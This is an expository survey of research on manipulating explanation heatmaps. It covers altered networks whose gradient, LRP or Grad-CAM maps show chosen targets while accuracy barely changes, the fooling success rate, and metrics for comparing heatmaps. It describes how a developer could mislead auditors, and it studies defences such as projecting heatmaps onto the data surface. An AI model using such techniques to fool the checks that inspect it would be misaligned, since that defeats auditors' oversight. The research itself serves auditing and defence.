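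Both bounds guarantee little for small images and sparse targets, although the actual error can be much smaller than either bound. For example, if a target heatmap has 5% of its pixels at 0.5 and the rest at zero, a blank heatmap has a mean squared error of 0.0125 from it, which already meets the tighter bound. The bounds tighten for larger images, such as ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 pixel values but at most 43 dimensions by Pope and colleagues' estimate.

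The limits of ±0.5 must also hold in the directions fitted to the surface, not just for each pixel's score. Suppose realistic digits come in brighter and dimmer versions, so that brightening a whole image moves it along the surface. A target with 0.5 in all 784 pixels has a slope of $0.5 \times \sqrt{784} = 14$ in that direction. No classifier that agrees with the original on the data can match this target, unless the original already responds to brightness that way. So the theorem covers almost any target, such as an arbitrary drawing, but not one that conflicts with how the model responds to realistic changes.

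The proof covers the input gradient, gradient × input and a basic form of LRP. It shows that a suitable function exists, but not that a network of ordinary size can represent it.

### The theorem in trained networks

Anders and colleagues altered trained networks so that their heatmaps would show the number 42, whatever the input. They used small convolutional networks for MNIST and for FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, and a VGG16 network for CIFAR-10. The 42 appeared in heatmaps for test images as well as training images. Similarity to the target was around 0.8 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical heatmaps score 1. The mean squared difference between the original and altered networks' probabilities was around 0.001, and accuracy changed by about 0.2 percent. One altered network's heatmaps showed the 42 whether they were computed with the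 input gradient, gradient × input or Integrated Gradients. Heo and colleagues had already changed heatmaps with little loss of accuracy, but Anders and colleagues could choose what the heatmap showed and also tried to preserve the probabilities.

How well they preserved them depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Original accuracy | Accuracy of the altered networks | Mean squared difference in probabilities |
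|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.97% | 98.84–98.96% | 0.0011–0.0013 |
| FashionMNIST | 94.72% | 94.48–94.68% | 0.00004–0.00015 |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.47% | 91.53–92.08% | 0.006–0.009 |

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. A mean squared difference of 0.009 corresponds to a typical difference of about 9 percentage points per class probability, so these networks are equally accurate to within 1 point but assign different probabilities. An auditor with the original network could detect the difference, but the regulator in Heo and colleagues' example could not, because the regulator has only the submitted model and an accuracy figure.

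### Does the argument survive real data?

Real data probably don't lie on one smooth surface. *Computing Diffusion Geometry* (2026) points out that low-dimensional structure is common, but most datasets have branches and a dimension that varies across the data. According to *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026), many image collections look more like several disconnected surfaces, one per class, with different dimensions. Separate surfaces hardly weaken the theorem, because its proof works one neighbourhood at a time.

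Noise is more of a problem, because if every pixel of a photograph can vary a little on its own, realistic images fill all $D$ dimensions and no direction is completely free. Suppose rounding makes taxes in the loan example differ from 40% of income by up to 0.001. The original and altered scores then differ by up to $0.001c$. With $c = 10$, gender's share falls from 90% to 6% while the scores differ by at most 0.01, which is negligible. With $c = 1{,}000$, the scores can differ by 1, enough to turn the woman's rejection into an approval. Noise therefore limits how far someone can change the heatmap while keeping predictions within a given tolerance, but large changes are still possible when the noise is small.

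The assumption about surfaces is only necessary for the claim that the two models will also agree on future images. The images in a fixed test set, even ten thousand of them, are separate points, which form a surface of dimension zero, so the theorem holds with $d = 0$. Some smooth function therefore gives the original outputs on all of them, with exactly the target heatmap on each.

Explaining probabilities instead of logits doesn't help here, although it solved the softmax problem. In the loan example, the altered model gives different probabilities from the original for applicants whose taxes don't match their income, and the slope of the probability reflects this as much as the slope of the logit does.

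Two models could give nearly equal outputs on every input and still have very different gradients. Srinivas and Fleuret add a small, fast wave to the training loss, viewed as a function of the input. A term such as $0.001\sin(10{,}000x)$ changes the loss by at most 0.001 but changes its slope by up to 10. On digital images, the change in output can be zero, because stored pixel values are multiples of 1/255 and $\sin(2\pi \cdot 255\,x)$ is zero at every one of them. Adding 0.001 times this wave to one logit changes no prediction on any such image, yet it adds 1.6 to the slope in that pixel. Integrated Gradients, computed exactly, would not change, because the added slopes cancel along the path from a black baseline. Real networks may be too smooth to contain such waves, but a tolerance on outputs does not by itself limit the difference between gradients.

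### Implementation invariance

Sundararajan and colleagues define a rule called implementation invariance, which requires a method to give the same heatmap for two models whose outputs are equal on every possible input, including values between the stored pixel values. They show that every method based on accumulating gradients along a path satisfies this rule, and they say that LIME does too. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) adds SHAP and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Methods that use sampling satisfy the rule apart from variation between runs.

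The rule depends on what counts as the output. Two networks whose logits differ only by a shift that softmax cancels compute the same function if the output is the probability, but not if it is the logit. Grad-CAM also uses the network's internal feature maps, so it can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

LRP is the disputed case, and a small example from Sundararajan and colleagues helps to settle it. These two networks compute the same function:

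$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

At $x_1 = 3$, $x_2 = 1$, both networks output 1, and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives both the scores 1.5 and −0.5. LRP gives 1.5 and −0.5 for the first network but 2 and −1 for the second. The LRP scores differ because the constant −1 sits in a different layer in each network and this version of LRP leaves it out when dividing up relevance. If the constant gets a share like any other contribution, LRP gives 3 and −1 for both networks, which equals gradient × input. Sarpong and Commey likewise note that a common form of LRP coincides with gradient × input in ReLU networks without such constants. Whether LRP satisfies the rule therefore depends on the version of LRP and the network's architecture.

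This is consistent with the findings of Anders and colleagues. Their two classifiers agree on the data but differ elsewhere, so an implementation-invariant method can give them different heatmaps.

### What ordinary training leaves open

Anders and colleagues argue that training hardly determines the slopes away from the surface, which then come out more or less at random. If so, ordinarily trained models should have this problem too. In *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) measured how much of a gradient lies along the surface. They used 1,024-pixel images of digits that a generative network had produced from ten numbers each, so they knew the 10-dimensional surface exactly. In an ordinarily trained network, the part of the gradient along the surface had on average 0.31 times the length of the whole gradient, compared with about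 0.1 for a random vector. Training clearly has some influence on the gradient's direction, but since lengths combine as squares, a gradient with a ratio of 0.31 still has about 90% of its squared length in directions that the data don't constrain.

Bordt and colleagues also proved that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that the gradient lies along the surface. They constructed a classification problem and a classifier with no test errors whose gradient lies along the surface for more than 49% of inputs and at right angles to it for more than another 49%. The classifier separates the classes by the widest possible margin and was not manipulated to produce these gradients.

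Yet gradient heatmaps of ordinary networks often look sensible, which is puzzling. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that a network's logits also contain an implicit model of what images in each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this. They trained networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and strengthened or weakened the implicit model. Strengthening it made the heatmaps better at finding pixels that the classifier could do without, and weakening it made them worse. Both changes lowered accuracy, from 78.0% to 72.2% for the strengthened network and 74.9% for the weakened one, so the experiment did not compare equally accurate models. The results still suggest that a sensible-looking heatmap can contain more information about the images than about how the network separates the classes.

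### Projecting the heatmap onto the data surface

Anders and colleagues address this by projecting the gradient at each input onto the directions along the surface, which removes the part of the heatmap that the data do not determine. Two classifiers with equal outputs on the surface have equal slopes along it, so their projected gradients are identical. In the loan example, projection turns all three sets of weights into about (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender's share is 88% for every value of $c$.

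For images, one first has to estimate the surface. On MNIST and FashionMNIST, Anders and colleagues did this by fitting a flat 30-dimensional patch to each image and its nearest neighbours in the training set. After they projected the heatmaps onto these patches, the heatmaps of the original and altered networks looked much alike, and the 42 largely disappeared. They then tried to manipulate the projected heatmaps directly, as a developer who knew about the defence would. On FashionMNIST, these were considerably harder to change than ordinary heatmaps, even when they put more weight on changing the heatmap.

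CIFAR-10 required more computation. Its images are too different for neighbours to reveal the surface, so the researchers trained a separate autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images, for each class. The procedure took about 48 hours on four graphics processors, even though the images are only 32 by 32 pixels. The researchers describe larger collections such as ImageNet as computationally demanding and challenging, and leave them to future work.

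The estimate also needs a value for $d$, which Anders and colleagues chose by checking how well the patch reconstructed the images. If $d$ is too small, projection deletes directions that the model uses on real data, and if it is too large, some of the free directions remain. For Integrated Gradients, most points on the path lie off the surface, so as a compromise the researchers use the original image's projection at every point. They justify this by its results rather than by proof.

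Projected heatmaps tend to look cleaner, which is poor evidence that they are right. In 580 of 600 side-by-side comparisons run by Bordt and colleagues, people found the part of the heatmap along the surface more structured than the other part. But a random vector along the surface also looks structured, even though it has nothing to do with the model. The researchers conclude that lying along the surface is necessary for a good explanation but not sufficient.

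Projection also removes information that an auditor may want. Suppose the government cuts the tax rate from 40% to 30%. The woman with an income of 0.5 now pays 0.15 in taxes. The bank's original model still gives her −0.85, but the model with $c = 1{,}000$ gives her 49.15. The large weights on income and taxes accurately described how that model would behave once the data changed, even though they had looked like a disguise.

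## Measuring how far two heatmaps differ

Anders and colleagues reported that their altered heatmaps matched an image of the number 42 with an SSIM of around 0.8. That figure means little unless we know which differences affect SSIM and what its value would be for two unrelated heatmaps. Other common measures can give a very different answer for the same pair, so an auditor should choose the measure before seeing the results.

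### The measures and a worked example

Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the scores that two heatmaps give to pixel $i$, $d$ for the number of pixels, and $T_k(a)$ for the $k$ pixels that heatmap $a$ scores highest. Top-k overlap is the share of these pixels that the heatmaps have in common:

$$\frac{|T_k(a)\cap T_k(b)|}{k}$$

Intersection over union, also called the Jaccard index, divides the number of top pixels that two heatmaps share by the number in at least one of the two sets. If the top-k overlap, the fraction of each heatmap's k top pixels that the other shares, is $s$, then intersection over union is $s/(2-s)$, so two heatmaps that share half of their top pixels score one third. *Enhancing Vision Transformer Explainability Using Artificial Astrocytes* (2025) uses the Dice coefficient, which equals top-k overlap when both sets have the same size.

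Pearson correlation compares the scores themselves:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Spearman correlation applies this formula to the ranks of the scores. SSIM, which engineers designed to measure the loss of quality in digital images, multiplies a comparison of the means by a comparison of the variances and the covariance:

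$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1+2\,\bar a\,\bar b}{C_1+\bar a^2+\bar b^2}\times\frac{C_2+2\,\mathrm{cov}(a,b)}{C_2+\mathrm{var}(a)+\mathrm{var}(b)}$$

The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ prevent division by zero. Software usually calculates SSIM in small windows and averages the results. A negative covariance can make SSIM negative, although some papers give its range as 0 to 1.

Mean squared error is $\frac{1}{d}\sum_i (a_i-b_i)^2$. The centre of mass, $c(a) = \sum_i a_i p_i / \sum_i a_i$, is the average pixel position weighted by score, where $p_i$ is the position of pixel $i$. The distance between two centres measures how far the heatmap as a whole has moved.

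Suppose two equally accurate models receive these heatmaps for the same image:

$$a=\begin{pmatrix}8&7&6\\5&40&4\\3&2&1\end{pmatrix}\qquad b=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3\\4&40&5\\6&7&8\end{pmatrix}$$

Both have a bright centre, but the weaker scores run in opposite directions.

| Measure | $a$ and $b$ | $a$ and $b$ with every score in $b$ doubled | Average when $b$'s pixels are in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
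| Top-3 overlap | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Intersection over union, top 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Spearman correlation | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0 |
| SSIM, one window | 0.93 | 0.59 | 0 |
| Mean squared error | 18.7 | 238 | 258 |
| Distance between centres, in pixels | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.55 |

The heatmaps are nearly identical by Pearson correlation and SSIM, somewhat opposed by Spearman correlation, and no more alike than chance by top-3 overlap. Pearson correlation is high because the centre pixel supplies 92% of the covariance. Spearman correlation gives that pixel no more weight than any other, so in a photograph where most scores are close to zero, it mostly compares the order of unimportant pixels.

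Top-k overlap ignores the order of pixels within the top $k$ and all pixels ranked below them. It exaggerates small differences between nearly tied pixels, since a tiny change can swap those ranked $k$ and $k+1$. It also depends heavily on $k$. In the example, the overlap is 1 for the top pixel, 0.33 for the top three and 0.2 for the top five.

All the measures in the table except the centre of mass compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same position. If one model's heatmap has a single bright pixel and the other model's has it one place to the right, their top-1 overlap is zero, although a viewer would call them nearly the same. Their centres of mass are one pixel apart. But the centre of mass doesn't measure shape. A heatmap with equal spots at the left and right edges has the same centre as one with a single spot in the middle. *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions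 Look Normal* (2021) uses a score for how tightly a heatmap concentrates around its centre, which would be different for these two heatmaps.

### What unrelated heatmaps would score

Two random heatmaps over $d$ features share $k/d$ of their top $k$ features on average. If $k is a fixed percentage of the features, this chance level does not depend on $d$. Apicella and colleagues, for example, set $k$ at 5, 10, 20 and 25% of the features, so chance overlap is 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.25 on every dataset they used.

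Only the spread around the average depends on $d$. The standard deviation of the overlap is

$$\frac{1-k/d}{\sqrt{d-1}}$$

If two heatmaps rank features independently at random, their top 10% sets share 0.1 of their features on average. The standard deviation of this overlap is 0.13 with 50 features and 0.004 with the 50,176 pixels of a 224 by 224 image. An overlap of 0.2 is therefore unremarkable for 50 features but far above chance for the image.

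The formula assumes that every set of $k$ pixels is equally likely. In real heatmaps, the highlighted pixels cluster together, and photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so unrelated heatmaps may well overlap more than the formula predicts. A more realistic reference is the overlap between one model's heatmap for one photograph and the other model's heatmap for a different photograph.

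Combining several measures into one score can hide the score that random heatmaps would get. The *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, which tests heatmaps under changes to the image, averages SSIM, the Jaccard index and a rescaled Spearman correlation. The rescaling gives a random order 0.5, so random heatmaps score at least 0.17 overall, even if the other two parts are zero. On CIFAR-10 images after a small rotation, LIME scored 0.28 to 0.30, only 0.11 to 0.13 above that minimum.

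Noise also makes heatmaps look more different on most measures. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved this for SSIM, Spearman correlation and a normalised mean squared error in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*. Unless the two heatmaps have negative covariance, all three measures show the largest difference when the heatmaps are uncorrelated, as pure noise would be. They were criticising weight randomisation, where noise makes a method look responsive to the model. When equally accurate models are compared, the same noise makes them look as if they rely on different evidence. Speckled gradient heatmaps can therefore look less consistent than smooth Grad-CAM heatmaps even if the two models work in the same way.

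### Signs, scale and resolution

Many methods give positive scores to evidence for a class and negative scores to evidence against it. Taking absolute values before comparing heatmaps removes this distinction. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) studied disagreement between methods on one fixed model, but an example from one of its interviews also applies here. In one explanation, a bankruptcy counted towards denying a loan, and in another it counted against denial. The two explanations could be identical after taking absolute values.

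Choosing between signed and absolute scores can reverse a result. Binder and colleagues point to earlier work in which Integrated Gradients failed the weight randomisation test on absolute scores but passed it on signed ones. Adebayo and colleagues, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), reported Spearman correlation both ways, which is safer when signs have a meaning. Definitions of "top-k" also differ. Apicella and colleagues use the highest scores, while Krishna and colleagues use the largest absolute values, so a strongly negative feature counts only under the second definition. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) drops negative scores because it compares heatmaps with records of where people looked, which cannot be negative. That reason does not apply when comparing two models.

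Scale matters because one model's logits can be twice as large as another's without changing any label. Doubling every score in $b$ made the mean squared error more than twelve times larger and lowered SSIM from 0.93 to 0.59. A common remedy is to divide each heatmap by its largest absolute score, but then a single extreme pixel rescales all the others. Binder and colleagues show that this makes the results less stable, and they divide by the root mean square instead:

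$$\tilde a_i = \frac{a_i}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j a_j^2}}$$

The mean squared error is then 0 for heatmaps that differ only in scale and 2 for uncorrelated heatmaps whose scores average zero. In the worked example it is 0.09, whether or not $b$ is doubled. Because rescaling makes the heatmap of a model that barely responds to the image as strong as any other, an auditor should also record each heatmap's original scale.

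Clipping is riskier. *Respect the model* (2024) cuts all scores off at −1 and 1 before measuring how far heatmaps differ. If the two example heatmaps weren't rescaled first, clipping would set every pixel in both to 1 and make them identical.

Resolution affects both the measured similarity and the similarity expected by chance. Two 4 by 4 heatmaps that each have one bright pixel, in neighbouring positions, have a Pearson correlation of −0.07. Averaging over 2 by 2 blocks changes the correlation to 1 if both bright pixels fall in the same block and to −0.33 if they fall in different blocks. The result should therefore hold at more than one block size before anyone relies on it.

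Enlarging a heatmap creates the opposite problem. When software stretches a 14 by 14 Grad-CAM grid to 224 by 224, the heatmap still contains only 196 independent scores. The standard deviation of a chance top-10% overlap is then about 0.06, not the 0.004 it would be if every pixel were independent, so a modest overlap can look far more significant than it is. Two heatmaps of different resolutions need a common grid, preferably the coarser one. *Respect the model* uses a related test that checks whether the highest-scored pixel lies on the object, and it allows a 15-pixel margin so that coarse heatmaps are not at a disadvantage.

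### Separability

Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, measure whether a simple classifier can tell which model a heatmap came from. They compute both models' heatmaps for the same test images, label each heatmap with its model, and train logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict the label. If its accuracy is $M$, separability and consistency are

$$S = 2\,|M-0.5|, \qquad C = 1 - \bar S$$

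where $\bar S$ is the average separability over all pairs of models. A classifier that can only guess has an accuracy of 0.5, which gives a consistency of 1. For two digit-recognition networks that differed only in the random seed, the accuracy was 0.973, so separability was 0.946 and consistency 0.054.

Watson and colleagues chose this measure because they considered cosine similarity and root mean squared error unable to quantify small but important changes. The measure detects small changes but doesn't show how small they are. Suppose two models receive identical heatmaps except in one corner pixel, which always scores 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the second. A classifier can separate them perfectly using that pixel alone, so consistency is 0, although the two heatmaps for any image look the same. A consistency of 0.054 therefore means that the models' heatmaps are easy to tell apart,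 not that they have only 5% in common.

Separability can also fail to detect a complete change, because the classifier isn't given information about which two heatmaps belong to the same image. If both models produced the same set of heatmaps, but the second model matched each one to a different photograph than the first did, the classifier would do no better than chance. Consistency would be 1 even though every photograph's heatmap had changed.

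When Watson and colleagues compared a network with itself, the accuracy was exactly 0.5 and three other measures of difference were exactly 0. Two independent runs of a sampling method would be very unlikely to agree that closely, so they apparently reused the same SHAP values for this check.

### Rerun variation

Rerun variation is the difference between two runs of one explanation method on the same model and input.

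Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, compared the variation in explanations that comes from SHAP's random sampling with the variation that comes from retraining the model. SHAP has to fill in the features it treats as absent, and it usually takes their values from a random sample of training records, called the background. The researchers used separate random seeds for training the model and drawing the background. They varied the model seed with the explainer's settings fixed, and then the background seed with the model fixed. They made five runs in each case, which gives ten pairs of explanations per person.

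The table shows their results for a transformer network and backgrounds of 100 records. The percentages come from reruns on a single trained model. The last column covers all five model types they tested and shows which source generally caused more disagreement.

| Dataset | Records | Features | Pairs of reruns with different top-3 features | Pairs with a different top feature | Larger source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
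| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 28% | 4.4% | Model, with exceptions |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 30% | 5.9% | Model, with exceptions |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | 24% | – | Explainer |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 49% | 42.9% | Explainer |

On the two large datasets, rerunning SHAP changed the explanation more than retraining the model did. Anyone comparing two models with one SHAP run each would have attributed to the models differences that SHAP's own sampling can produce. Explanations could vary even when the predicted probability was high. One applicant in German Credit had a 94% predicted probability of being a bad risk, yet no feature appeared in the top three in more than three of the five runs.

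The study doesn't perfectly separate variation between models from variation between reruns, because SHAP also samples combinations of features and the background seed did not control that sampling. With up to ten features, 1,024 evaluations cover every combination. German Credit has 65,536 combinations, so some of the variation that the study attributes to the model there may be rerun variation.

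The choice of measure mattered as much here as in the worked example. By Euclidean distance, practically none of the pairs of reruns exceeded Hwang and colleagues' threshold, while up to 49% did by top-3 overlap. They call this an "illusion of stability". Small changes can reorder features with similar scores but barely affect the Euclidean distance.

The thresholds also explain part of the contrast between 49% for top-3 overlap and 0% for Euclidean distance. For top-3 overlap, a single changed feature was enough to count as a difference. For Euclidean distance, the threshold came from a model that divides a total score of 0.4 among the features at random. With ten features, the formula gives a threshold of about 0.125, which is large when all the scores add up to only 0.4. The explanations could therefore have been unstable despite the 0% result, and the changes counted in the 49% may not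 all matter to the applicant.

For mean squared error, an auditor can subtract rerun variation directly. Suppose that each run returns the model's average heatmap plus independent noise. Let $D_{AB}$ be the average error between a run on model A and a run on model B, and let $D_{AA}$ and $D_{BB}$ be the averages between two runs on the same model. The part due to the models is

$$D_{AB} - \tfrac{1}{2}(D_{AA}+D_{BB})$$

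If the three values are 0.010, 0.004 and 0.002, the difference between the models accounts for 0.007. The runs need independent seeds, because if both models share a background sample, some of the noise cancels in $D_{AB}$ and the formula subtracts too much. Hwang and colleagues held the explainer's settings fixed when they varied the model, and compared the two sources of variation without subtracting one from the other.

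To correct a Pearson correlation for rerun noise, the auditor divides the correlation between models by the geometric mean of the two models' rerun correlations. A correlation of 0.6 between models and 0.8 between reruns on each model implies a correlation of $0.6/\sqrt{0.8\times0.8} = 0.75$ without the noise. Top-k overlap has no such simple correction, so the auditor should report the overlap between models alongside the overlap between reruns. An overlap of 0.60 between models is little evidence of a difference if reruns on one model only reach 0.65.

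It is better to reduce the noise first, by averaging several runs or using a larger background. On Give Me Some Credit, raising the background from 100 to 1,600 records lowered the share of reruns with different top-3 features from 49% to 19%. Replacing the random sample with 100 cluster averages also made reruns agree, but it changed the explanations. For a decision tree, 89% of the explanations based on cluster averages had different top-3 features from a run that used all the training data, compared with 6% for random samples. Repeating runs also takes a lot of computing time, as one run over 9,000 people took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor.

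### How the measure and the settings change the conclusion

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, compared four measures on many more models. They trained 100 networks on each of three tabular datasets and 20 on a collection of news texts, changing only the random starting weights, and kept those within 5% of the best accuracy. For every pair of networks, they compared explanations of the inputs that both labelled the same way. Two of the measures counted disagreements among the top features, one taking sign into account and the other ignoring it. The other two were Euclidean distances, one between signed scores and the other between absolute scores.

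The two types of measure usually gave very different results for the same networks. Which type showed more disagreement depended on the dataset and the explanation method. Müller and colleagues advise against relying on either type alone.

Some of the gap comes from the scales. On the three tables, unrelated explanations would disagree on about 75% of the top features, but Euclidean distance has no comparable baseline. The researchers divided each LIME and SHAP distance by the largest one they observed, so those values are relative. They applied the gradient methods to probabilities, so small distances there may simply reflect the faint heatmaps that confident predictions produce.

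Differences between heatmaps also depended on the methods' settings. Müller and colleagues compared repeated runs of SHAP on the same network, using a breast cancer dataset with 30 features. The average Euclidean distance between two runs was about 83,000 with 25 samples, 0.45 with 50 and 0.21 with 125. Twenty-five samples, the default in the software they used, were probably too few to determine 30 scores.

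The number of samples a method needed also varied between networks trained on the same data. For SmoothGrad on a dataset of dry beans, 50 samples were enough for 39 of the 99 networks, while 12 needed 125. If an auditor tunes the setting on one model and applies it to another, they can mistake extra noise in the second model's explanations for a difference between the models. The auditor should find out how many samples each model needs and use the larger number for both.

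Even then, explanations can still vary a lot between reruns. Müller and colleagues considered a setting sufficient once the next larger one no longer cut the variation in half, but this rule doesn't limit how much variation remains. On the news texts, SHAP explanations of the same network still differed by an average of 0.95 between runs with 300 samples, the largest number they tried.

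## The fooling success rate

Heo and colleagues proposed the fooling success rate (FSR) to measure how many of a model's explanations would mislead someone, which a regulator can't learn from the distance between two heatmaps. The FSR is the share of test images whose heatmaps have changed enough, by a preset threshold, to count as fooled.

Measuring it takes two models. One is the reference, an ordinary trained network. The other comes from a worst-case search, which trains the reference further and rewards changed heatmaps while keeping the classification loss low. Each of the $n$ test images then gets a score $t_i$ for how far its heatmap has changed in the intended way, and the researcher fixes an interval $R$ of scores that count as fooled:

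$$\mathrm{FSR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[\,t_i \in R\,]$$

Suppose five images score 0.05, 0.12, 0.19, 0.21 and 0.40, and any score up to 0.2 counts as fooled. Three of the five qualify, so the fooling success rate (FSR) is 60%. If the threshold were 0.25, the fourth image would also qualify and the FSR would be 80%, even though the models and heatmaps were the same.

Heo and colleagues tried four kinds of change, each with its own score and interval:

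| Kind of change | What the score measures | Interval that counts as fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | Mean squared difference between the altered model's heatmap and a target that is 1 in a chosen region, such as the image's border, and 0 elsewhere | [0, 0.2] |
| Top-k | How much importance the altered model's heatmap still gives to the pixels in the original heatmap's top k% | [0, 0.3] |
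| Centre of mass | Distance between the centres of the two heatmaps, divided by the image's diagonal | [0.1, 1] |
| Swapped classes | Spearman correlation of one class's new heatmap with the other class's original heatmap, minus its correlation with its own original | [0.5, 2] |

The first three kinds are meant to make heatmaps uninformative, which Heo and colleagues call passive fooling. They call swapping classes active fooling, because the heatmap then highlights the wrong object. They tested active fooling on pictures assembled from photographs of African elephants and fire trucks. If the altered model's elephant heatmap has a correlation of 0.4 with the original fire truck heatmap and −0.2 with the original elephant heatmap, the score is the difference, 0.6, and the picture counts as fooled.

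The four intervals are not equally demanding. The location score doesn't use the original heatmap at all, and it can be low even when the heatmap still highlights the right object. Take a 7 by 7 heatmap with scores from 0 to 1, a target border one cell wide, and an object that fills 8 of the 25 inner cells. If the altered model's heatmap has 1 in every object cell, 0.8 in every border cell and 0 elsewhere, the location score is

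$$\frac{8\times 1^2 + 24\times 0.2^2}{49} = 0.18$$

This counts as fooled, although the object is still the brightest part of the heatmap.

The top-k score adds up absolute heatmap values, so a heatmap that kept its pattern but became fainter could also count as fooled, unless the software rescales each heatmap first. For the centre of mass, a tenth of the diagonal is about 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or the width of one cell in a 7 by 7 Grad-CAM grid. The test for swapped classes is much stricter, because a new elephant heatmap unrelated to either original scores about 0 and doesn't count as fooled, even if it is useless.

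### Results on ImageNet

Heo and colleagues altered three ImageNet networks, VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121. Some searches targeted Grad-CAM and others targeted LRP. The team computed LRP at a late layer because they found that version easier to manipulate than pixel-level LRP. The table shows the FSR for the targeted method on 10,000 randomly chosen validation images. The loss in accuracy on all 50,000 validation images is in brackets, in percentage points.

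| Kind of change | Method targeted | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | Grad-CAM | 89.2% (0.9) | 97.3% (1.9) | 81.8% (0.7) |
| Fixed location | LRP | 87.5% (0.6) | 83.2% (3.1) | 26.6% (1.9) |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | 96.0% (0.3) | 99.9% (1.4) | 98.3% (1.3) |
| Top-k | LRP | 96.3% (0.8) | 61.5% (2.4) | 53.8% (2.1) |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | 81.0% (1.8) | 67.3% (1.4) | 72.7% (2.0) |
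| Centre of mass | LRP | 99.9% (2.0) | 63.3% (2.7) | 51.9% (1.6) |

All but one of the 18 rates are above 50%. They come from validation images that the search never used, so the changes carried over to new pictures.

Swapping classes worked less consistently. On 200 held-out pictures, the search that targeted LRP swapped about 95% of VGG19's LRP heatmaps, about a third of ResNet50's and none of DenseNet121's. The search that targeted Grad-CAM fooled 70% of VGG19's fire truck heatmaps but only 1% of its elephant heatmaps. It fooled 87.5% of ResNet50's fire truck heatmaps and 76% of its elephant heatmaps, but no more than 4% of either kind on DenseNet121.

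A regulator who distrusts one explanation method might compute a second one and look for disagreement. This only helps if a model altered to fool the first method doesn't also fool the second, so Heo and colleagues measured how far the fooling transfers:

| Kind of change | Method targeted | Method measured | VGG19 | ResNet50 | DenseNet121 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed location | LRP | Grad-CAM | 0.8% | 42.1% | 35.7% |
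| Fixed location | Grad-CAM | LRP | 5.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Top-k | LRP | Grad-CAM | 31.5% | 46.3% | 62.3% |
| Top-k | Grad-CAM | LRP | 30.9% | 5.3% | 1.9% |
| Centre of mass | LRP | Grad-CAM | 49.9% | 66.4% | 66.8% |
| Centre of mass | Grad-CAM | LRP | 66.3% | 0.8% | 21.8% |

On ResNet50 and DenseNet121, searches that targeted LRP often fooled Grad-CAM as well, while searches that targeted Grad-CAM mostly failed to fool LRP. Heo and colleagues noticed this asymmetry but didn't explain it. VGG19 doesn't show it, so it may depend more on the architecture than on the two methods. On DenseNet121, all three searches in the table that targeted LRP fooled Grad-CAM more often than LRP. On ResNet50, the search meant to swap LRP heatmaps fooled Grad-CAM on 90.5% of the elephant heatmaps and LRP on only 34%.

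Checking a model with a second heatmap method therefore gives some protection against a developer who didn't expect the check, but less against one who did. Anders and colleagues built single networks that fooled three gradient-based methods at once.

One transfer result looks suspicious. When the search moved Grad-CAM heatmaps to a fixed location, the FSR for the plain gradient was 0.0% on VGG19 and ResNet50 but 92.1% on DenseNet121, which is higher than the 81.8% for Grad-CAM itself. The fooling may have transferred that well, or the unaltered DenseNet121 may already have had gradient heatmaps that scored below 0.2, which the location score would also count as fooled. Rates for the unaltered networks would show which explanation is right, but Heo and colleagues don't give them.

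### Are the altered networks equally accurate?

Heo and colleagues put the loss at around 2 points of Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the network's first answer, and around 1 point of Top-5 accuracy, which counts its first five. The average Top-1 loss over all 24 altered networks, including those with swapped classes, was 1.6 points. But six lost more than 2 points, and ResNet50 fell from 76.1% to 73.0% when the search moved its LRP heatmaps to a fixed location.

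I would not call a loss of 3.1 points equal accuracy.

The 50 ResNet-50 networks that D'Amour and colleagues retrained with different seeds had a standard deviation of about 0.1 points, so this difference is much larger than ordinary variation. The 3-point tolerance that Asare and colleagues used in their study of digestive tract images would exclude this network and admit the other 23. Heo and colleagues set no tolerance in advance.

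Their main finding still holds under a stricter standard, though. Six of the 24 altered networks lost less than 1 point of accuracy, and in those six the search fooled the targeted method on at least 76% of images. The smallest loss was 0.2 points, for the ResNet50 whose Grad-CAM heatmaps the search had swapped. On VGG19, top-k changes to Grad-CAM reached an FSR of 96% with a loss of 0.3 points.

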